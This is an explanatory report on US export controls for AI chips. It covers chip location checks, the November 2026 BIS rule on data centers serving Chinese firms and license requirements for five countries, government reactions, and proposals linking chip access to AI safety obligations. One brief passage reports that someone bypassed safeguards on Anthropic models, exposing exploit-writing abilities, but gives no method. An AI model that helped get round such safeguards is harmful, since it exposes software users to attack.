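The proposed Chip Security Act would require exported chips to report their location. The usual method, which BIS suggested for validated end users, times a chip's reply to a trusted server to calculate the farthest away the chip could be. A chip in Johor, just across the border from Singapore, could answer a Singaporean server within 2 milliseconds, which would place it within 200 kilometers. If someone moved it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, its reply would take at least 26 milliseconds. Because the owner can delay a signal but not speed it up, they could cheat only by extracting the secret key that identifies the chip and having a machine in Johor answer instead.

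Such a test could cover every chip several times a day, and it might have revealed within hours what happened to Megaspeed's missing 50,000. But a chip that stops replying may be broken, switched off or in China, and the test would not show which. It would also do nothing about renting, since a chip in Johor sends the same reply whoever is using it. Catching a forbidden customer requires the data center to identify its customers and report on them. BIS turned to that problem in November 2026, and *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls its action the first policy response to the Huang scandal.

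## The November 2026 rule: formal repeal and new license requirements

On November 19, 2026, BIS repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule and replaced it with two narrower controls. One covers data centers anywhere in the world that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The other requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

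Like the Diffusion Rule, the new regulation is an interim final rule, and comments are due by January 19, 2027. The chip industry had complained in 2025 that the Biden administration was rushing its rule out, but the Trump administration also gave no prior notice of its own rule, which runs to 132 pages, according to Johnson. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Agencies don't usually credit others with their own regulations. Others may have taken over the drafting because BIS was facing questions at the time about its investigation of Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company with the missing chips.

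### Data centers that serve Chinese companies

BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, and confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule narrows that position by regulating the chips that a provider uses, but it still does not regulate the service itself.

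Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or to one whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The rule applies wherever the data center is located, although Johnson describes it as covering data centers in the embargoed countries. The Japanese cloud company that rented thousands of Blackwell chips to Tencent would now need a license, even though Japan is a close ally.

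"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP. In H100s, that is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758.

About 300 of the newer GB200s would reach the same limit. INF Tech, the Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, was probably far above it. If those chips were as fast as the GB200, their total TPP was 92 million, almost eight times the limit. A customer renting 758 H100s and running them at 40% of their 16-bit speed could perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. That is less than a tenth of the 10²⁶ operations at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights, so BIS has set the limit well below the scale of frontier training.

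The threshold applies to "aggregate" TPP, which suggests that BIS adds up the TPP used by all of a data center's Chinese customers. If so, ten start-ups renting 100 H100s each would put their provider over the limit.

An operator also has to add up the TPP of linked data centers, which Morrison Foerster describes as those networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. If a company rents Chinese customers 500 H100s at a site in Malaysia and another 500 at a site in Indonesia, each site has a TPP of 7.9 million, which is below the threshold. But if the sites are linked, the total is 15.8 million and the company needs a license. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest. A Chinese company could also stay under the limit by renting 700 H100s from each of several unrelated providers. That would work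 for running finished models, but training a single large model is much harder on chips that are not closely connected.

**Changes of use.** The control still applies after the chips have been sold. Suppose a Thai operator buys 5,000 H100s to serve a local bank and later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese carmaker. The chips don't move, but the EAR treats a change of end use within a country as a transfer, so the operator needs a license. It needs one even if it bought the chips secondhand and had no part in the original export. The requirement also applies if the chips are built into a foreign-made server. A foreign product with only a small share of controlled American parts usually falls outside the EAR, but BIS has ruled out that exemption for servers containing these chips.

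The rule requires no license for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users, because BIS considers them less of a security threat. ByteDance could therefore use any number of American chips in Malaysia to decide what TikTok users see next. But ByteDance also develops AI models, and the same chips can do both jobs. The data center's operator would have to know what its customer was running, which may be hard to check without looking at the customer's data.

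BIS will review license applications for remote access case by case, whereas it would normally refuse to let a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary buy Blackwell chips. Renting the most powerful chips is therefore easier than buying them, although BIS describes the rule as aligning remote access with the controls on physical shipments.

**Existing services.** Data centers that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for an operator that wants newer chips every year but matters less to one that already has all the chips it needs. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable", so operators may dispute whether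 they have to apply at all.

### The five countries

BIS says the five countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies now need a license to ship advanced chips to any of them or to transfer the chips to another user within one of them. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS grouped the five with the countries that already needed licenses. It has normally approved sales to those countries since 2023, so it will probably approve most ordinary sales to the five as well.

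Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an American ultimate parent, are exempt if the seller reports the shipments. The reports are monthly, starting on December 1, 2026, according to *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026). Amazon can therefore fill a data center in Malaysia with AI chips without a license, but a Malaysian, Japanese or German company cannot. The exemption covers only the license requirement for the five countries, so Amazon would still need a license to supply more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers.

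The preference has the same security rationale as the share of chips reserved for American operators in Qatar. It also gives American companies a commercial advantage, because an American cloud company can order immediately while its local competitors wait for a BIS decision.

BIS also threatened governments directly. It said it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule and consider:

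- restrictions on imports from the country;
- new license requirements for chips going there;
- a downgrade of the country's status in the export control system;
- Entity List designations and temporary export bans for the foreign companies or people involved.

The threatened downgrade would be the opposite of the change the Emirates received in July 2026, when BIS moved them into a more favorable Country Group. Import restrictions could hurt more because they would affect industries with no connection to AI. They would also be a blunt penalty for a government that tried and failed to stop smuggling, so it matters a great deal how BIS distinguishes governments that tolerate smuggling from those that enforce the rules weakly.

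The evidence for choosing these five is thin. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS published no country-by-country account of diversion and did not establish that more licensing would work better than enforcing the existing rules. Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia all appear in the Megaspeed investigation. Brazil is harder to explain, because the best-known smuggling cases ran through Southeast Asia. India is not on the list, although C4ADS found shipments of restricted chips passing through it to China. BIS may have intelligence it cannot publish, but the five governments cannot respond to evidence they haven't seen.

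The rule also affects chip designers. If a designer is in a country that needs licenses, BIS now gives the factory fewer ways to overcome the presumption that an advanced logic chip is meant for AI. A designer in Singapore would apparently find it harder to get an ordinary processor made in Taiwan than before November.

### What BIS repealed and what it kept

The table is based on the accounts by Gayed and Morrison Foerster.

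| Provision of the January 2025 rule | Since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Worldwide license requirement for advanced chips | Repealed; the older regional requirement applies, plus the five countries |
| Tier 2 country quotas | Repealed |
| License exception for Tier 1 buyers | Repealed |
| Low-volume exception, about 1,700 H100s a year | Repealed |
| Data-center validated end users, with their caps | Repealed |
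| Control on closed model weights, including those trained abroad | Repealed |
| License exception for chip manufacturers | Kept |
| Worldwide foreign-direct product rule for advanced chips | Kept |

The last provision is essential to the new controls, because without it sellers could have avoided the license requirement by shipping straight from Taiwan.

Because the control on model weights has ended, a developer can store a closed model of any size in most countries without a license, though the general bans on certain users and uses still apply. The new rule controls the computing power needed to train and run advanced models but does not specially protect a finished model.

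For small orders in these five countries, the new rule is stricter than the one it replaced. Under the Diffusion Rule, a Malaysian university could have bought 100 H100s without a license, but it apparently needs one now.

### One order under four regimes

Consider a Malaysian-owned data-center operator that wants 20,000 H100s, with a total TPP of

20,000 × 15,832 = 316,640,000.

Under the 2023 controls, it could simply buy them and rent them to Chinese companies for ordinary commercial work.

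The Diffusion Rule would have required a license, because the order was almost 12 times the low-volume limit. BIS would normally have granted the license, since the order would have taken only 40% of Malaysia's quota for 2025 to 2027. The operator could have avoided the quota by becoming a national validated end user, with an initial allowance of almost 40,000 H100s. To qualify, it would have had to meet the security requirements, and Malaysia's government would have had to give assurances.

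From May 2025 to November 2026, the operator could again buy the chips without a license in practice, although the published regulations still required one. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) and *Enforcement pause has limits* both explain that a seller to a Chinese-owned operator would have needed a license throughout. BIS's May 2026 guidance gave companies that had misjudged the license requirement a partial reprieve, letting "bona fide" data-center operators keep using and servicing their chips until further notice. Baker McKenzie's *BIS clarifies that license requirements for advanced computing items* discusses this as a possible safe harbor.

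Today the operator needs a license because it isn't American. Its order isn't subject to a quota, but there is also no published security standard it could meet to qualify for approval.

| Regime | Buying 20,000 H100s | Renting them to Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 controls | No license | Generally allowed |
| AI Diffusion Rule, if enforced | License within the national quota, or validated end user status | As a validated end user, permission needed to train models above the control threshold |
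| Non-enforcement, May 2025 to November 2026 | No license in practice | Generally allowed |
| Rule of November 2026 | License, no quota | License needed above 12 million TPP, except for recommender systems |

The control on renting could cost the operator more than the license to buy. Only 757 of its chips, less than 4%, could serve Chinese customers without another license. Suppose it had planned to rent them 6,000 chips at $2 an hour. If BIS refused, the remaining 5,243 would have brought in about

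5,243 × $2 × 8,760 ≈ $92 million a year.

The operator loses this money only if it can't find other customers. While computing power is scarce, the operator should find them fairly quickly, so the condition costs little. In a glut, the condition could determine whether the data center makes a profit.

### How governments and companies reacted

Singapore has the strongest grounds for complaint, since it was among the first countries to sign Pax Silica, the American coalition for secure AI supply chains. Its government responded cautiously, with a joint statement from two ministries reported in AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). The ministries defended the country's reputation and said they did not condone companies that used Singapore to break other countries' laws. They were also talking to American officials about "trusted access" for Singaporean companies, which could mean an exemption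 like the one for American companies. If so, Singapore would be negotiating its own terms, as the Gulf states did.

Thailand was more accommodating. Its vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country was prepared for the rule, did not want to be a transshipment hub and would examine data centers more closely (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Indonesia was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it would affect investment. Brazil's reaction received much less attention.

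Malaysia had the most to lose. Its data centers have attracted nearly $100 billion in investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to follow the American rules. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government also asked Washington for clarification and planned to notify 117 approved data-center projects once it had the official requirements. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported a call for more guidance and support for companies applying for licenses.

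In parliament on December 1, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted a condition that American companies export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States, but he rejected similar limits on Chinese and other foreign investors, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). The BIS rule restricts advanced chips entering Malaysia and the customers who may use them, but it doesn't limit where American factories there can sell, so Anwar was probably describing wider trade negotiations. His remarks still show how weak Malaysia's bargaining position is. He said the country has "no other choice" if it wants to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries.

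Investors expected the rule to hurt. Shares in one Malaysian company, MN Holdings, fell by as much as 19% on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). That was the day's low, so it reflects surprise more than lasting damage. Serene Nah, Asia-Pacific head of the American data-center company Digital Realty, stressed that the rule was still interim, Ang reports.

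Gayed, who writes a newsletter for investors, calls the repeal one of the largest acts of deregulation in modern technology policy and welcomes the advantage it gives American companies. He recommends Nvidia's shares in the same article. "Deregulation" is accurate for most of the world, but companies in the five countries went from needing no license in practice to needing one for almost any order.

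### Congress

John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he said that the most advanced American chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". That is true of Blackwell chips but not of the H200. Under licenses that BIS had approved by May 2026, Alibaba could buy 75,000 H200s for use in China, but a Malaysian data center now needs separate permission to rent 800 H100s to Alibaba.

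Some members of Congress want a firmer legal basis for the control on renting. BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which mainly covers goods, software and technology, and a later administration could withdraw the rule as easily as this one withdrew the previous rule. The Remote Access Security Act would extend the statute to remote access. The House passed the bill in January 2026, and by March Latham & Watkins had published guidance to help exporters prepare for it, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The Chip Security Act would instead address smuggling, through location checks. Any bill that has not passed both chambers by January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends, will lapse.

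### Tiers under another name?

The new system still sorts countries into groups. Buyers in Germany or Poland generally need no license. Buyers in Saudi Arabia or Malaysia need one but can expect approval in ordinary cases. China and the other D:5 countries face the strictest rules. Approved users in the United Arab Emirates need no license under a separate arrangement.

The middle group is much smaller than Tier 2 was. Only about 50 countries, including the embargoed ones, now face license requirements because of their location, whereas the Diffusion Rule put about 150 countries in Tier 2 alone. No country has a quota. Most of the governments that objected in 2025 are now outside the middle group, including India, Israel, Switzerland and the EU members that had complained about second-class treatment.

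The comparison is less favorable for the five new countries. All were in Tier 2, and exports to them again require a license because of their location. They have lost the exception for small orders and the published route by which a company could qualify for hundreds of thousands of chips. A Malaysian operator willing to build windowless server rooms and pay for annual audits has no assurance that doing so will help its application.

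Under the Diffusion Rule, companies from 18 partner countries shared many of the privileges of American ones, and a Japanese cloud company could have applied for a single approval to build almost anywhere. Under the new rule, BIS treats that company like a local one in Singapore or Brazil and exempts only American companies there.

A country's status depends more on its government's conduct than it did under the tiers. The Diffusion Rule offered a larger quota to governments that gave assurances, while the new rule threatens to downgrade countries whose governments tolerate evasion. This gives Thailand a reason to inspect its data centers, but BIS has not told the five countries what they must do to get off the list.

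## Proposals to make chip access depend on AI safety obligations

The conditions on American chips since 2023 have mostly been security obligations, meant to keep chips and model weights away from people who shouldn't have them. The buyer must guard the building, screen its customers and not resell the hardware. A safety obligation would instead cover the models that a legitimate buyer trains or runs on the chips. The buyer might have to test them for dangerous abilities, keep them below some limit or report accidents.

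A company can meet every security obligation and still cause harm. For example, an approved operator in the Emirates could guard its chips so well that nothing is stolen or diverted, and use them to offer a model that teaches any customer how to make a virus more contagious.

### What the regimes actually required

In the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited government assessments that AI models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and support powerful cyberattacks. The rule responded by limiting who could hold the technology and requiring holders to secure it. The table sorts each regime's published conditions by type.

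| Regime | Security | Safety of the buyer's models | Commercial or political |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 controls | Limits by location, ownership, user and use | None | None |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Guarding, customer screening, inspections, storage rules for weights | None, though some large training runs needed permission | Less reliance on Chinese equipment; caps on computing power abroad |
| Gulf deals, 2025–2026 | Measures against diversion, reporting, customer screening | None published | Investment in the United States |
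| Emirates' status since July 2026 | General rules on users and uses | None | G42 must become American or reapply |
| Full-stack packages | Seller describes its cybersecurity and export compliance | None | American ownership and content |
| H200 sales to China, 2026 | Customer screening, limits on remote access | None | 25% share for the US government; cap on volume |
| November 2026 rule | License to supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | None | Exemption for American companies in the five countries |

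No published condition required a foreign buyer to meet a safety standard for its models. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) groups the criteria for national validated end users under ownership, physical security, supply chain, personnel and acceptable use, which covered matters such as unlawful surveillance. BIS could have asked about testing before it permitted a large training run, but it published no test that a model had to pass.

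The terms for China came no closer to imposing AI safety obligations. They required an independent laboratory to test the chips but did not require any testing of AI models. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that applicants had to identify their customers' end users in eight places, including Russia and Iran. Customers that sold AI as a service also had to commit to disclosing any transfers of model weights. The volume cap was a commercial condition. CNAS (2026) estimated that it would let China buy computing power equal to nearly 900,000 H200s, so the 879,000 chips that BIS had approved by May probably came close to the cap.

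Unpublished terms might include a safety obligation. Microsoft's private agreement with G42 covers the "responsible use of AI", which could mean anything from a statement of principles to mandatory testing.

The US government has also considered asking for political loyalty. According to Stanciuc's *Pax Silica* (2026), a draft letter in August 2026 warned 35 countries, all signatories of Pax Silica or a related AI statement, that they could not also join China's rival AI framework.

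In 2026 the US government restricted access to American AI models, rather than chips, on apparent safety grounds. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) describes a letter that required a license before any foreign person could receive Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Reports suggest that someone had bypassed the safeguards and exposed the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. As the supplier, Anthropic had to make the more widely used model safer, and it restored international access to that model on July 1 with tighter safeguards (*Sovereign by necessity*, 2026).

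The Institute for Progress recommends that full-stack packages include the means for buyer countries to evaluate AI models themselves. These would be designed in consultation with CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, but buyers would not be required to use them.

### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposed a much more direct link between chip access and AI safety obligations six months before BIS published the Diffusion Rule. The United States and its democratic allies would form a group that most other countries could join. Members would commit to regulating the most advanced AI at home, sharing its benefits, and stopping nonmembers from undercutting the first two commitments.

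The agreement would bind governments, which would bind the companies in their territory. Any frontier system developed or deployed in a member country would have to meet common standards aimed at preventing global catastrophe. Governments would find the likely developers by monitoring the largest users of cloud computing. O'Keefe suggests that developers start by testing their models for dangerous capabilities before deployment. The agreement would cover only models that had such capabilities, with clear rules on whether and how developers could release them.

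An international organization would issue the standards, and each member would write them into its own law. O'Keefe proposes three ways of checking compliance. Experts from the organization could inspect or evaluate a country, and members could assess each other, as members of the Financial Action Task Force, the anti-money-laundering body, do. The most powerful members would also use their intelligence services and diplomacy. A country that failed to comply could be expelled, which would cut it off from advanced AI hardware and software.

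Benefit-sharing is meant to compensate members for taking on these duties. It could include subsidized use of models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity or cash. O'Keefe wants the recipients to lead in deciding which benefits would be attractive. He also warns that a country could collect chips and model weights and then leave the agreement. Offering models over a network would avoid most of this problem.

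### Stricter and looser versions

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, written in September 2024, Belfield (2025) proposes that countries create an International AI Agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to set standards and monitor compliance. A country without a certified system of AI regulation could not import large quantities of the most advanced chips until it complied.

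At home, such a country might require risk assessments before the largest training runs, secure data centers, reports on how operators used their chips, and independent tests before a model's release. Belfield proposes introducing the checks in stages. Chip companies and their biggest customers would first report transfers to a registry, which could start with six companies. Random audits would follow, and later the chips might confirm their own location. Suppliers would withhold chips from countries outside the agency only in the last stage.

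A draft treaty published in 2025 goes much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to the development of AI that could surpass humans. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlled weights, and monitor those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. At 40% of their 16-bit speed, 16 H100s need

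10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 158 million seconds,

or about five years, to reach the banned level. The 1,700 H100s that one buyer could have imported each year under the Diffusion Rule's low-volume exception would get there in 17 days.

Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Countries outside the treaty would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and anyone who still tried to build such a system could face sanctions or more forceful disruption. The draft's supporters acknowledge that the political will for a treaty does not exist yet, so they also propose working toward the treaty in stages.

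*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would leave more to individual governments. National agencies would follow shared safety standards but issue their own export licenses, after considering the chips, the buyer, the intended use and the quantity. Violators could face large fines or lose export privileges, access to chip-design software, or firmware updates. Withholding updates would affect chips a buyer already had, whereas revoking a validated end user's status would not have. Those chips would presumably keep working on the old firmware, however.

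*The Open-Weight Paradox* (April 2026) proposes a "safety-conditioned export framework" in which manufacturers would build tamper-resistant modules into chips so that auditors could check compliance wherever the chips went. Regional authorities, set up under bodies such as the African Union or ASEAN, would do the checking and settle disputes. The paper predicts that manufacturers would prefer one international standard to several national ones, and compares this with the aviation standards that nearly 200 countries have adopted. That argument may persuade Nvidia, but it gives the US government less reason to let a regional body decide whether a buyer has complied.

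### Leverage and the nuclear comparison

All of these proposals rely on control over a scarce input. According to O'Keefe, more than 90% of the chip supply chain's value comes from the United States and its democratic allies. Belfield compares chips with the nuclear goods that major exporters jointly control. Each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country can't simply stockpile them and then ignore its promises.

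Civil nuclear trade is the main precedent for these proposals. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) restricts exports of nuclear material and equipment to countries that comply with International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards. US law also bars American companies from selling certain nuclear materials and technology to a country until it has signed a "123 agreement", named after a section of the Atomic Energy Act. The system has lasted for decades, and 178 countries belong to the IAEA.

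But nuclear safeguards mainly check that nobody diverts material to weapons, so they are closer to a security obligation than a safety one. Reactor safety is largely a separate matter, and the treaty doesn't make trade depend on it. The precedent is therefore a better argument for inspecting data centers for missing chips than for testing the models trained there.

The nearest nuclear equivalent to a limit on AI training is the "Gold Standard", under which a buyer gives up uranium enrichment and reprocessing and accepts more intrusive inspections. Leaders of both parties in Congress wanted these terms for Saudi Arabia, according to the Arms Control Association. The agreement that the United States and Saudi Arabia signed in July 2026 instead supports the Saudi plan to acquire enrichment technology (Arms Control Association, *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*).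 It could permit enrichment up to 20%, and Saudi Arabia has refused the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which would allow wider inspections (Arms Control Association).

BIS relaxed the chip rules for the Emirates in the same month. In both cases Washington gave a Gulf partner better terms without the strictest conditions its own experts and legislators had sought, even though the nuclear rules are far older and Congress can formally review each nuclear agreement. O'Keefe also points out that AI chips have many more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. Withholding them therefore does more damage to ordinary business.

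### Objections and the replies to them

Buyers might turn to another supplier. Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on chips and hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. O'Keefe concedes that an independent Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken his agreement unless China joined it. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* counters that Beijing will subsidize its chipmakers anyway, because it knows Washington could cut off sales at any time. Strict controls would therefore slow China's AI development without adding much to its effort to make its own chips.

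This reply is more convincing about China than about buyers in other countries. A Malaysian company has no chip industry to protect, so it will compare the two offers, and safety duties make the American one more expensive.

Inspectors can count chips, but observing what developers do is harder, because a model's dangerous abilities may show up only in testing. O'Keefe acknowledges that nobody knows whether the necessary checks can work at an acceptable cost. Gibson Dunn doubted that BIS could enforce even the Diffusion Rule's control on models trained abroad, since foreign developers might not know about it or might refuse to comply.

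Belfield argues that the largest training runs are too big to hide. He expects those in 2030 to use about 5 gigawatts of power and tens of millions of H100 equivalents, so regulators would have only five to ten companies to watch. An auditor could also send puzzles to randomly chosen chips, without seeing the operator's data. If a chip failed to return an answer in time, it might be in use for an undeclared training run.

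Belfield acknowledges that his proposals make much less sense if developers learn to train powerful models with far less computing power. The draft treaty cites an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 3.7 × 10²² in three years, so a fixed threshold would gradually stop covering the models it was meant for. To address this, the treaty would also restrict AI research, which few governments would accept just to buy chips.

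Buyers may also resent terms that the supplier doesn't follow. Belfield notes that critics fault the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for allowing only some countries to have a dangerous technology, and he expects the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to resent similar limits on chips. He replies that the existing export controls already exclude some countries, while his agreement would at least give them a way to regain access.

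O'Keefe has a better reply, because the United States would have to hold its own developers to the same standards. But he worries that governments will be lenient with national champions and resist rules for AI systems they build themselves. The draft treaty would put the United States and China under identical limits. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, also think any deal to slow AI development must bind both countries, since China won't agree to permanent second place. They want Washington to be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get one.

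Finally, the next US administration may drop the condition, and a country that passed an AI safety law to qualify for chips would still bear the law's burdens. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* says the Trump administration's erratic, deal-driven approach already makes it hard for companies to plan. *Sovereign by necessity* notes that a later president could also bring similar conditions back, because dropping the Diffusion Rule left the underlying export-control law intact.

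O'Keefe proposes turning the informal cooperation among chip-producing countries into an agreement with procedures that restrain its most powerful members. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is more doubtful and finds that shared export controls are difficult to make robust if a country later decides to break the agreement. Building the checks into chips, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes, would help somewhat because the hardware would remain in place after a change of government, but the US government would still have to be willing to refuse chips to a country that failed the checks.
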